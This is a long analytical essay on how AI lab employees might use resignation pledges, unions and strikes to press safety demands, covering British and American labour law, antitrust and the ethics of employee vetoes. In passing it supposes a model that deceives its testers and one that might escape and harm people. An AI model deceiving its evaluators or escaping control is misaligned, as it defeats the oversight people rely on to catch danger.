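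Another worry is that the company will cross the line only when it no longer needs the signers. Lovely argued in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* (May 2026) that AI workers' leverage would soon decline. *AI safety has 12 months left* predicts that the shortage of safety researchers may last only another 12 to 18 months. That forecast matters less for the engineers who train models, but it is a good reason to choose an early trigger, such as the company refusing an outside test, instead of waiting for a disastrous test result. Signers could also set a deadline, for example by promising to leave if the company has no testing agreement by 1 June 2027, so that managers couldn't escape the pledge by postponing the decision.

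Few people will give up millions of dollars over a small breach, so a pledge to resign at an early trigger is hard to keep. This favours a graduated pledge, under which signers would refuse work on one project after a first breach and resign only after a serious one.

A pledge that attracts few people could leave its signers with less leverage than before. If 40 of a lab's 5,000 employees sign, managers learn they have little to fear, and other worried employees may conclude they are almost alone. According to the May proposal, a failed pledge could still be useful as evidence that governments shouldn't rely on researchers to restrain the industry, but politicians could just as easily take it as evidence that researchers weren't worried.

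The simplest protection is to hide the total as well as the names until the quorum is reached, as Cashman does in the basic version of the model. The May plan would publish totals from the start, which might help a campaign that was going well but would expose a weak one. Hiding the company names might not help much, because Anthropic had by far the most signers of the July letter and people would probably guess that the highest total was Anthropic's.

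If the signers leave, the company may lose its most cautious people. A pledge to stop only capability work avoids much of this problem, because safety researchers can carry on. A large quorum also helps. If 30 of a company's 100 engineers are unusually cautious, a quorum of 60 ensures that at least 30 of the others leave with them. The cautious engineers also stay at work until the company crosses the line set in the pledge, and they may have more influence there because managers know what would make them leave.

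Finally, labs outside the pledge could catch up. A reader of the May proposal estimated how long a pause could last before the leaders lost their advantage. On an index of AI capability, the best model then scored 160, and the best from a company the reader considered untrustworthy scored 155. Leading labs were gaining about 13.6 points a year, so the gap equaled a little over four months of progress. The reader put the likely range at two to five months and concluded that a year-long pause would need people at xAI to join.

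The author agreed that the second-tier labs were close behind, and had put xAI and Meta on the list partly for that reason. The estimate is an argument against a long halt at one lab, but not against every pledge. A company that had to wait 30 days for an outside test would keep most of its lead, and could continue developing its next model while it waited.

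## Unions and labour law as a route to safety demands

People who organise a pledge have to find signers, keep their names secret and hope the company doesn't dismiss them. The law helps unions with much of this, and union members can strike without giving up their jobs. But the law also restricts what unions can fight about. Neither British nor American law obliges a company to bargain over which AI models it releases or who may buy them.

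### The drive at Google DeepMind in London

No frontier lab has recognised a union. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to win recognition for two, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and the larger Unite. In spring 2026 the CWU asked its members at the lab whether to seek recognition, and 98% backed it. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) dates the vote to April, while *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (Communication Workers Union, 2026) dates it to May. The union did not say how many members voted, and *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) notes that nobody had asked the rest of the staff.

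The union drive grew out of anger over Google's military contracts and its deletion of the promise not to build weapons. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the staff want Google to restore the promise, stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, create an independent ethics body, and let each employee refuse a project on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff could regain leverage by getting "a seat at the table" in ethics reviews, in deployment decisions or even on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

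DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering research strikes, in which they would hold back any work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. Such a strike did not seem close by December. Sofia Liguori, who had supported the union before she resigned, told Steinhorn, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them voluntarily. On 19 May it refused, but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that this would delay any legal process to force recognition.

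The talks failed. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and had listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, gives both accounts and says the organisers expected a ballot within months. The ballot had not yet taken place at the start of December.

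### How a British union wins recognition

The unions applied at a good time, because the rules for applications received from 30 October 2026 are easier to satisfy than the old ones. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10% of the workers in the proposed group must already belong to the union. If more than half do, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, which the union wins with a majority of the votes cast.

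Steinhorn reports that the group would include 1,200 people, though other accounts say about 1,000. If it has 1,200, the unions need 120 members to get their application accepted. The organisers hope more than half of the office will vote, but the law sets no minimum turnout. If half voted, 301 people could win recognition for all 1,200. Before the Employment Rights Act 2025 changed the rules, a union also needed 40% of the whole group to vote for it, which would have been 480 people here.

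The committee has ten working days to decide whether to accept an application. It then gives the two sides 20 more to agree on which jobs the union would represent, and takes up to ten to decide for them if they can't. Even without extensions, a dispute over this could last until mid-January. Once the committee accepts the application, neither side may threaten or bribe workers to influence the result. If the company did so and then ignored an order to put it right, the committee could declare the unions recognised.

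After the committee accepts a union's application, it can't accept another from that union for substantially the same group for three years. A union that loses a ballot must wait three years from the defeat. Losing a ballot early in 2027 would therefore stop these unions from reapplying until early 2030, a long delay for researchers who say they must organise before AI can replace them.

A rival union could also block an application for recognition. On 30 October, unions gained the right to enter workplaces to recruit, and three days later Google announced that it would let another union, Prospect, into its British offices. Stan reports that Prospect wants a say in pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. An access deal is not recognition, but the committee must normally reject an application if the employer already recognises another union for even one worker in the group. An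 employer facing a demanding union therefore has some reason to reach an agreement with a milder one first.

### Pay, hours and holidays

If the DeepMind unions win recognition, the law will entitle them to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google made use of this from the start. In Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), a spokesperson described the rejected request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" and did not mention weapons. According to Steinhorn, the lab's lawyers now argue that staff could not use recognition to negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on.

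The unions have been running a separate campaign for recognition across Google UK since the layoffs of 2023. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on the same three subjects, pay, hours and holidays. The unions know that this narrow scope is a problem. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* includes "Isn't recognition for just pay, hours & holidays too limiting?" in its list of common questions.

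Even on pay, the committee can make the company follow a bargaining procedure but can't make it agree to anything. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that an employer must also give a recognised union information it needs for bargaining, and must consult it on large-scale redundancies and, if the union asks, on health and safety. Health and safety here covers people at work, so a union couldn't easily use this right to demand the results of a test for whether a model helps people build biological weapons.

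Google can agree to more than the law requires. If the unions won the ballot, they could offer to compromise on pay in return for an ethics body. Well-paid researchers would have little reason to reject this trade, but Google might well prefer to raise pay instead.

A British union can also call a strike without being recognised, but the strike must concern a trade dispute. This is a dispute between workers and their own employer, mainly about matters such as terms and conditions. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa because its members objected to apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts.

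The right to refuse projects on moral grounds looks much like Denning's clause. Of the DeepMind demands, it probably has the best chance of supporting a lawful strike, while the demand that Google end its military contracts is one of the weakest. Later judges have warned that a union can't turn a political quarrel into a trade dispute just by asking for a clause, so the staff would have to want the right for its own sake.

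### What American employees may do together

Most frontier lab staff work in the United States, where the main labour law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives employees the right to act together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1959 seven non-union machinists in Baltimore walked out because their workshop was bitterly cold. Their employer fired them, and in 1962 the Supreme Court ruled the firings illegal.

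The machinists were complaining about their own working conditions. The law gives less protection to employees who complain about what their company does to other people. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, denied protection to nursing home workers who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted on the patients' behalf. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's firing of technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their dispute over a new contract.

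An AI researcher who protests against a reckless release is more like the nursing home workers than the machinists. A catastrophe would harm her along with everyone else, so the Board might not see her protest as a complaint about her job. She would have a better case if she also objected to something that affected her directly, such as pressure to sign off on tests she hadn't finished. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 would have raised a similar difficulty, because American courts have generally protected protests over the choice of a manager only where the choice affects the protesters' own work.

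If a majority of employees in a suitable group vote for a union, the company must bargain with it over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The two sides may discuss any other lawful subject if both are willing, but under a 1958 Supreme Court ruling, neither may insist on it to the point of deadlock.

*First National Maintenance* (1981) is the leading case on which business decisions an employer must bargain over. A New York cleaning company quarrelled with a nursing home over its fee, ended the contract and dismissed the 35 employees it had assigned there. They had recently voted for a union, which wanted to bargain over the decision. The Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay, but not over whether to end the contract. For decisions like this one, which eliminate jobs but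 are based on profitability, bargaining is compulsory only if its benefits for labour relations outweigh the burden on the business.

The court treated some decisions as even less open to bargaining because they affect employment only indirectly, and its examples included "product type and design". The release of a model seems to belong in this category, so an American AI union could not insist on negotiating the conditions for release, even if its members thought the model could kill them. It could insist on negotiating canteen prices, because the same court had ruled two years earlier that Ford must bargain over the price of food in a factory canteen.

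### Supervisors, replacements and danger

The act excludes supervisors, and a company can generally fire them for joining a strike. Someone counts as a supervisor if they use independent judgement to exercise any one of several powers over other employees, including hiring, dismissing, disciplining, promoting, assigning or responsibly directing them. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. Many of the people who would be hardest for a lab to replace are team leads, so these exclusions could remove much of a union's leverage.

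However, a job title alone doesn't make someone a supervisor. A "tech lead" who reviews colleagues' code and suggests who should fix what may have no real power over them, and if the company claims that she does, it has to prove it. Labs with loose hierarchies might find that difficult.

Strikers also risk losing their jobs. When radio operators at Mackay Radio in San Francisco went on strike in 1935, the company brought in staff from other cities. After the strike collapsed, Mackay refused to take back five men active in the union. In 1938 the Supreme Court ruled against the company for singling them out, but added that an employer may fill strikers' jobs permanently and need not dismiss the replacements. The court didn't need that remark to decide the case, but it has shaped American strikes ever since. Replaced strikers remain entitled to suitable vacancies as they arise. If they struck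 over an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of the National Labor Relations Act by the employer, they can have their jobs back as soon as they offer to return.

*Mackay Radio* is less of a threat to workers who are hard to replace. A lab could legally fill the jobs of 60 striking training engineers, but it would have to find 60 other people who could do their work.

Under section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" are not on strike, so they are protected even if their union has signed a contract that forbids strikes. But the danger must be at their place of employment, and in 1974 the Supreme Court required objective evidence of it, not just an honest fear. Methane in a mine easily meets this test, but a model that might escape and harm people everywhere is not obviously a danger at the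 office, and its developers disagree about whether it is dangerous at all. Staff who relied on section 502 alone would therefore be taking a serious risk.

### Striking and resigning

The same section states that nobody can make an individual work without consent, and that quitting is not illegal. Employees can therefore resign over a military contract, a model or a chief executive's personality. They have no right to come back, whereas strikers keep a claim to their jobs if their demands fall within a limited range.

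| In the United States | Full strike | Research strike | Mass resignation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the company end the job? | It can't fire protected strikers, but can replace them | Usually yes | The signers end it themselves |
| Right to return | Yes, though replaced strikers may have to wait for a vacancy | None after a lawful dismissal | Only if a settlement provides it |
| Unvested shares | Depends on the terms of the grant | Keep vesting unless the company dismisses the person | Normally lost |
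| H-1B visa | Striking does not by itself end the worker's status | Unaffected unless the job ends | Up to 60 days to find another sponsor |
| Demands | Mainly working conditions | The same, but with little protection | Anything |

The research strike is legally risky in the United States because the Board has long allowed companies to dismiss employees who keep working and drawing pay but refuse part of the job. A DeepMind engineer in California who copied her London colleagues' plan could lose her job, whereas a full walkout over the same working conditions might be protected. The pledge proposed in May, which would have let signers come to work and do only safety research, carries the same risk.

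Mass resignations carry their own legal risks. Senior employees owe their company loyalty while they work there, so a vice president who recruits her whole department for a rival could be sued. An engineer who only tells her managers that she will leave runs much less risk.

### Whether a safety union could work anyway

In a 2026 thread on X, Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who used to work at the National Labor Relations Board, disputed much of the pessimism about an American safety union. He was replying to the person who wrote the proposed resignation agreement, who had doubted that a union could bargain over safety, include team leads or survive a strike. After the exchange, that person thought a union was possible.

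A company must bargain with its employees' union over many things that would make it easier for them to resist an unsafe decision, even if it need not bargain over the decision itself. The most obvious is a "just cause" rule for dismissals. American employers can normally dismiss people for any reason that isn't specifically illegal, but a union contract can require a fair reason and let an outside arbitrator decide whether the employer had one. An engineer fired for refusing to skip a safety test could then appeal to the arbitrator.

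A contract could also guarantee that shares keep vesting during a strike, give people on visas a long notice period, or ban lifelong promises not to criticise the company. A strike fund could cover ordinary living costs, but not the loss of millions of dollars in stock. These terms reduce the personal losses that make resignation threats hard to believe. They also give staff a lawful reason to meet, count their supporters and find out what each person would be willing to do before a crisis.

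The practical case is weaker. Steinhorn cites official figures showing that 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with 10% in other fields. The Alphabet Workers Union has organised Google staff in the United States since 2021, but most of the workforce has never joined, so Google doesn't have to bargain with it. A majority at a lab would have to vote for a union whose main purpose was something the company didn't have to discuss, and many voters would reasonably ask what the union would do for them.

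DeepMind's organisers hope to give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic an example to follow in Britain. One organiser told Steinhorn that Americans worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a movement in the US. The organiser thought Anthropic's staff were too devoted to Dario Amodei for this to be easy, although some were interested, particularly those worried about who controls the company.

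### Pledges across rival companies

American antitrust law usually treats an agreement among competitors to produce less as a conspiracy. A joint pledge by researchers at five labs to stop work would also reduce those labs' output. Congress exempted labour in 1914, declaring that human labour "is not a commodity", and widened the exemption in 1932. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court explained that a union is exempt as long as it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside labour.

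The antitrust exception for collective action by workers covers only employees. In 1983 about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C. refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott because the lawyers were independent businesses. An AI consultant with several clients should therefore be more careful about signing a joint pledge than an engineer employed by a lab.

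It is less clear whether employees stay exempt when their motive is to protect the world. The closest precedent is from 1980, when American dockworkers refused to handle cargo for the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled on their boycott in two cases in 1982. In one, it held that the refusal was a labour dispute despite its political motive, so the 1932 law barred the employer from getting a court order against it. In the other, it held that the union had run an illegal secondary boycott by hurting an importer it had no quarrel with.

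These cases suggest that a cross-company pledge is legally safest if each signer withholds work only from her own employer, over what that employer asks her to do. A cloud company's staff would take a greater risk if they refused to serve a lab in order to change the lab's policy. No court has ruled on a pledge to slow AI down, and a careful organiser would get legal advice before publishing one.

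The greatest danger to a union making safety demands is probably that executives join in, because a union loses its antitrust exemption if it helps companies restrain competition. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1945 in a case about a deal between New York electricians and equipment makers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

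The suit was over what the companies' leaders had done, not their staff, but it shows how leaders' support, which made the July letter so easy to sign, could harm a pledge to stop work. The law generally protects rivals who jointly ask the government for a slowdown, as the letter did. But if a chief executive signed a pledge that her researchers and a competitor's would stop training on the same day, the pledge would look much like an agreement between the two companies. Organisers would be wise to keep executives off the list, even though they would lose the most persuasive names.

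### The strike at the New York Times

The best recent test of how much damage striking software staff can do is the 2024 strike by the Times Tech Guild, which represents about 600 engineers, designers, data analysts and product managers at the *New York Times*. The guild won its recognition vote in 2022. After more than two years without a first contract, its members walked out on 4 November 2024, the day before the presidential election. They wanted higher pay, limits on compulsory office attendance and protection against dismissal without just cause, and they asked readers not to play the paper's games, such as Wordle, during the strike.

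The strikers timed their walkout for the election, when the paper most needed its website. A failure on election night was supposed to force management to agree to a contract, but the site stayed up, as did the live forecast that millions of readers watch. The strikers went back to work a week later without a contract. In December the two sides agreed on one that included just cause protection and guaranteed raises. The strike may have hastened that agreement.

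JS Tan, who studies labour in the tech industry, and Clarissa Redwine, who helped organise the union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, argued in 2026 that tech workers often misjudge where their leverage lies. The *Times* strike is an example. Engineers who get a call whenever something breaks can easily overestimate how much would break without them. Good engineers spend years building systems that run unattended, and managers can put off any risky change until the strike is over.

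A frontier lab's chatbot would probably also keep answering questions for weeks after its engineers walked out, which casts some doubt on Liguori's view that the labs "cannot afford strikes". A strike would disrupt a large training run sooner, because people have to notice and repair faults while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. The lab would also fall further behind its competitors every week that its researchers weren't working on the next model. DeepMind staff who talk of withholding improvements to Gemini, rather than switching it off, may have judged their leverage better than the *Times* strikers did. But the loss would build up slowly, so they would need to strike for much longer than a week. Colleagues who joined them from Google's American offices could be fired on the first day.

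## Whether employees should have a veto over AI company decisions

Suppose Daniel and his colleagues succeed, and the chief executive postpones the release. They have overridden her on a decision that was hers to make and that may matter more to people outside the company than to anyone in it. Whether they should have this power depends partly on what they use it for.

If a lab wants to sell a model for choosing military targets, an engineer can refuse to work on it, but her manager will probably find someone else. If so many engineers refuse that nobody can build it, the employees have vetoed it. They might also refuse to do any work until the lab spends a fifth of its computing power on safety research. They would then be directing what the lab does as well as blocking projects they oppose.

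People often defend or attack one of these with an argument that fits another. "Nobody should have to build weapons against her conscience" is a good reason to let the engineer refuse, but not to let her stop a willing colleague. "Staff shouldn't run the company" is a fair objection to the research demand, but hardly to her own refusal. In 2020, some Minneapolis bus drivers refused to drive police to protests or take arrested protesters to jail. *There Is No Such Thing as an Illegal Strike* counts the city's drivers among the first workers to protest on the job over police violence against Black people. The police could use other vehicles, so the drivers controlled little beyond their own participation.

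### The freedom to leave together

The simplest argument for employee power is that nobody may force a person to work. *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* bases the right to strike on freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The same three freedoms cover a joint threat to resign. If an employee may quit, discuss quitting with colleagues and tell the public why, it is hard to see why he should lose any of these rights because hundreds of others do the same.

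However, the law sometimes forbids people to do together what each may do alone, as when rival companies agree to produce less. Antitrust law exempts employees mainly because one employee is normally much weaker than her employer. Even an engineer with millions of dollars in shares can't stop a valuable release alone, though she may not seem weak.

Employees' freedom to leave is a good reason not to ban resignation threats, but it can't show that a particular threat is good. The same freedom would also protect staff who threatened to quit unless the company skipped a safety test that was delaying a share sale.

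### Bosses who answer to nobody below them

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls most workplaces private governments. Managers give orders and punish people who disobey, and they can treat their reasons as none of the employees' business. Anderson doesn't think the right to quit solves this. Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate, and an employee who quits leaves her boss in charge of the employees who stay. Anderson therefore wants employees to have a voice in how their firm is run, but she doesn't insist on a particular way of arranging it.

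*In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) argues that firms are similar enough to states that the case for democracy applies to both. It answers objections based on a firm's purpose and fragility, its owners' property rights, and its employees' consent, freedom to leave and lack of expertise. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) uses the same comparison against two common claims, that employees don't know enough to run a firm and that only people who supply capital should have a say. Few people today would take away citizens' votes because they lacked expertise or property. The claim about expertise is especially weak at a frontier lab, where the staff often understand the product better than the directors.

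Property rights also don't settle whether employees should have a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* cites the philosopher Christopher McMahon's example of someone who lends friends a car but doesn't gain authority over everything they do.

In 2020, Anderson, Landemore and Ferreras signed a manifesto saying that employees should have a "collective right to validate or veto" the choice of a chief executive and major strategies (reproduced by Robeyns (2020) in *Work. Democratize, Decommodify, Remediate*). Top managers would need a majority in each of two chambers, one representing workers and the other shareholders. Ferreras has developed this into a plan for all large firms, described in Penguin Random House's *Worker representation is the first step toward democratizing the economy*. One worry, raised in *Workplace Democracy, the Bicameral Firm, and Stakeholder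 Theory*, is that the chambers could deadlock. Another is that there would be no clear standard for judging managers once they stopped putting shareholders first.

A resignation threat is a crude substitute for an elected chamber. Under Ferreras's plan, a recruiter's vote would presumably count as much as an engineer's. With a resignation threat, 60 people who know how to run the biggest training jobs could overrule 5,000 colleagues, and shareholders would have no second chamber to block them.

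A reader who commented on the manifesto raised a harder problem by asking, "would you insist on worker's democracy for the NYPD?" Police officers have the same interest as other employees in fair shifts and fair dismissals. But if they could veto rules on the use of force, the people they police would have less protection. A frontier lab is similar when its decisions mainly affect outsiders. Anderson's argument supports giving staff a say over the people who give them orders, but not letting staff decide for everyone else. The Stanford entry describes economic democracy as control of the economy by all citizens, which would be a reason to give the public a say in how labs release models.

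Anderson also worries more about other workers than about frontier lab staff. She sets aside a small elite who can dictate their own contracts, and some AI researchers now belong to it. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch defends strikes as resistance to oppression, since most workers can quit a particular job but can't afford to quit work. In Boston Review, he described "an economy where the many are made to work for the few". His argument applies less to an engineer with $10 million in vested shares, who could afford to stop working.

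But she also needs Gourevitch's theory less. *Radicalizing Rights* (2022) describes the dilemma he was trying to solve. Strikes often fail unless strikers violate basic liberties, for instance by blocking other people's way into work, so either the right to strike is ineffective or those liberties aren't really basic. Engineers who are hard to replace can avoid the dilemma by staying at home.

### What insiders know

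A better argument for giving AI staff some power is that they see dangers outsiders can't. The Google employees who opposed classified military work in April wrote that they knew from working on AI that the systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). They felt being close to the technology "creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses (Daily Sabah, *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*, 2026).

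Knowing how a model fails is different from knowing whether a war is just, and Sam Altman drew roughly this distinction at a staff meeting in March, after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reported that he said the Pentagon would listen to the company's expertise but didn't want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. He told employees that they might approve of one strike and disapprove of another, but "you don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026).

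Altman's line is reasonable up to a point. If an engineer knows that a model mistakes one school bus in 50 for a military truck, a general needs to hear it, and the engineer's job doesn't make her a better judge of foreign policy. But whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what the model is for, so she can't give useful advice without some view of its use, and the general can ignore her advice.

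Employees' inside knowledge usually justifies letting them warn people before it justifies letting them block decisions. An engineer who can take her evidence to a regulator with the power to stop a release has much less need for a veto. But outside checks on frontier labs are still weak. Federal review of their models is voluntary, and Google can't monitor classified use of Gemini. Sofia Liguori, who signed the April letter, was particularly concerned about AI agents because they can act so independently. She compared the deal to handing over "a very powerful tool" while giving up control of its use, The Next Web reported.

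### Unelected engineers

On 27 February, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his post, reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, he said the president and the American people would decide what their armed forces did, "not unelected tech executives". Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence contractor Anduril, warned of "corporate executives having de facto control over U.S. foreign policy" (Fortune, 2026). Leamer (2026), who runs a group that promotes American leadership in AI, similarly argued that officials, unlike private contractors, answer to voters.

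These critics were talking about companies, but much of their criticism applies even more strongly to employees. A chief executive answers to a board that can dismiss her, but if 600 engineers delay a model that would have helped doctors save lives, nobody can vote them out, and no court is likely to make them compensate the patients. Anthropic's 5,300 employees are about one in every 1.5 million people on Earth, and nobody chose them to represent the rest.

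Most employees own shares in the company, so they could use a veto to protect its stock price instead of the public. OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares when they threatened to leave in 2023. Staff in a similar position might threaten to leave if a cautious board paused training just before a stock market listing.

Still, the officials' argument doesn't show that a company overrides an election by refusing to sell to the government. Luckey said he would let the government tell him whom he could and couldn't sell to, and a law that forbids a sale does bind everyone. But a government that wants to buy something is normally a customer, and a company can turn a customer down. If elected leaders think they need more power than a customer has, they can legislate, as Congress did in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to put defence orders first.

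Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that the company supported every lawful use of its AI for national security except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reported that two weeks later the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models and keeping to the company's terms. This makes it harder to believe that the terms were crippling the military.

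Elected officials also disagreed with one another. On the day of Hegseth's post, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent him a letter insisting that decisions to use deadly force "must remain in human hands". Altman said of the surveillance question, "I don't think this is up to me to decide", citing his respect for the democratic process (Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*). But a department's preferred contract terms are not law, so if Altman accepted them, he was making a decision too.

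The officials had a better point about timing. They told Axios they feared that Anthropic might start raising questions about the use of its technology at a critical moment, which the company denied (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). Engineers who object can do much more harm by walking out in the middle of an operation than by objecting before their company signs a contract. If the company declines the contract, the military can find another supplier, but soldiers may have no time to replace the system during an operation.

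### The same rule for three demands

In 2023, OpenAI's staff demanded that the board reinstate the company's chief executive, and in 2026 Google's staff demanded that the company refuse a lawful military contract. No lab's staff has publicly threatened to resign unless the company halts a training run that they think could be catastrophic.

| Possible rule | Reinstate a chief executive | Refuse a military contract | Halt a training run |
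| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People may withhold their own work | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff should help govern their firm | Strongest claim | Some claim, as it is major strategy | Some claim, but outsiders have more at stake |
| Staff may refuse a task but not choose what the company does instead | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff may block a decision if someone accountable can still reverse the result | Hard to justify | Allowed while other suppliers exist | Allowed if the halt is short |

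The first rule doesn't distinguish between the demands. The second gives an awkward result at OpenAI. Staff have a good claim to a say over a chief executive because he has power over them every day. But they also forced out directors, which weakened the one body meant to represent outsiders.

Rewording a demand can change how the third rule classifies it. "Bring back Altman" is an instruction to the board, while "we refuse to work for a company that dismissed Altman" only describes what the signers will do, but the board would face the same choice either way.

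The last rule is harder to evade because it depends on what can happen after the staff win. If engineers halt a training run for 60 days while outside specialists examine it, the company can then resume. It has lost two months if the engineers were wrong, but they may have prevented irreversible harm if they were right. A permanent halt is much harder to defend on these grounds.

When Google's staff asked it to refuse the Pentagon, the government could still buy from other labs or go to Congress. If the staff of every frontier lab had refused together, they would have had much more power, but they would also have been making defence policy. Uniting staff across labs therefore gives organisers their best chance of success but makes the campaign harder to justify.

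The 2023 demand was the worst because the staff wanted to remove the directors who might have reversed their victory. They could have asked the board to publish its evidence and wait two weeks for an independent investigation. An investigation did eventually take place, but Altman was already back in charge.

We can test whether this rule is just a preference for caution by applying it to different causes. Suppose staff threaten to leave unless the board replaces a reckless chief executive with a careful one and removes any director who objects. Many people who fear AI would approve, but the demand has the same fault as the one in 2023. Now suppose engineers refuse to build a chatbot's content filters because they consider them censorship. Safety advocates might be appalled, but the rule allows the refusal as long as the company can hold back the chatbot and hire someone else to build the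 filters.

So the rule doesn't always favour the cautious side, but it isn't neutral either. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer soon would say that deaths during a delay are as irreversible as any other loss. Someone who thinks China will overtake America during a halt would also deny that the lab can simply resume. These are disagreements about facts, and they matter more as the halt gets longer. A two-month delay seems reasonable to check for a catastrophe, but a two-year delay might not be, and the staff of one company are in a poor position to decide that.

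### Conditions a campaign might have to meet

A demand can pass this test and still come from people who were pressured into signing or who stand to profit. The philosopher Waheed Hussain considered a similar problem with shoppers who use their spending to bring about social change. *Democratic Ethical Consumption and Social Justice* (Albertsen, 2022) lists Hussain's six conditions for such campaigns. A campaign must leave everyone's basic liberties intact, serve a reasonable idea of the common good and avoid questions the democratic process has already addressed. Its decisions must be representative and deliberative. It must produce arguments that could support legislation, and it must try to raise awareness of the issue and, if necessary, put it before legislators.

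The philosopher Nicole Hassoun objects that if a parliament has addressed a question badly, shoppers shouldn't have to wait for it to try again. Albertsen concedes this and suggests a softer rule, that people should prefer democratic decisions when these work at least as well as private pressure, or when nobody knows which works better.

Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, object to Hussain's approach. They argue that it is incoherent to apply his conditions to people who shop for a cause but not to people who only want a good price. The same problem arises for AI staff. An engineer can threaten to leave over her salary without anyone calling it undemocratic, so it seems strange to hold her to a higher standard when she is trying to prevent deaths. The best answer is probably to apply the conditions to any threat that would seriously affect outsiders,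 whatever its motive, since engineers who would let a hospital's AI system fail for a raise also owe the public an explanation.

Perhaps the most obvious condition is that staff should give public reasons, so that outsiders can judge whether the demand makes sense. But an honest explanation might reveal trade secrets, or how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. In that case, staff could give the details in confidence to an outside specialist and publish only a summary. Public reasons also don't prove sincerity, since almost anyone can think of a public-spirited argument for what they already want.

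Narrow demands let a company keep control of everything else. Anthropic called its two exceptions narrow, but Hegseth saw them as an attempt to take over military decisions. Both can be right, because a single exception may cover the use a buyer cares about most. Narrowness alone is also a weak safeguard, since a demand to reinstate a particular chief executive is about as narrow as a demand can be, yet it determines who runs the company.

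A secret ballot would protect people from the pressure to sign that some of OpenAI's staff reportedly felt in 2023. Organisers could hold the ballot first and collect public signatures only if it passed. But a ballot works poorly if only a few people understand the danger. Suppose 40 engineers have seen a model deceive its testers, and 5,000 of their colleagues have never worked on it. The 5,000 could easily outvote the 40 who know most. It makes sense to require a ballot before anyone claims to speak for the staff, but the 40 shouldn't need permission to stop their own work.

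Organisers should also disclose what signers stand to gain. Individual shareholdings are private, and knowing that everyone at Anthropic owns shares doesn't help much. Organisers would tell readers more by stating in the letter that a share sale is due next month, or that a rival has offered the signers jobs. Disclosure can embarrass a campaign, but it can also strengthen it, because staff who own valuable shares are easier to believe when they ask for a halt that might make those shares worth less.

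Finally, staff could promise to accept an outside review. They would stop work on a training run, give independent examiners their evidence, and end the joint refusal if the examiners found the run safe enough. This would address much of the complaint that staff answer to nobody, but the examiners would have to be independent in practice. Hassoun discusses the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood products and includes logging companies in its decisions. Critics say this weakens its environmental aims. Albertsen argues that a process doesn't become representative because companies defend their own interests in it. An AI review panel that depends on the labs for its fees would face the same criticism.

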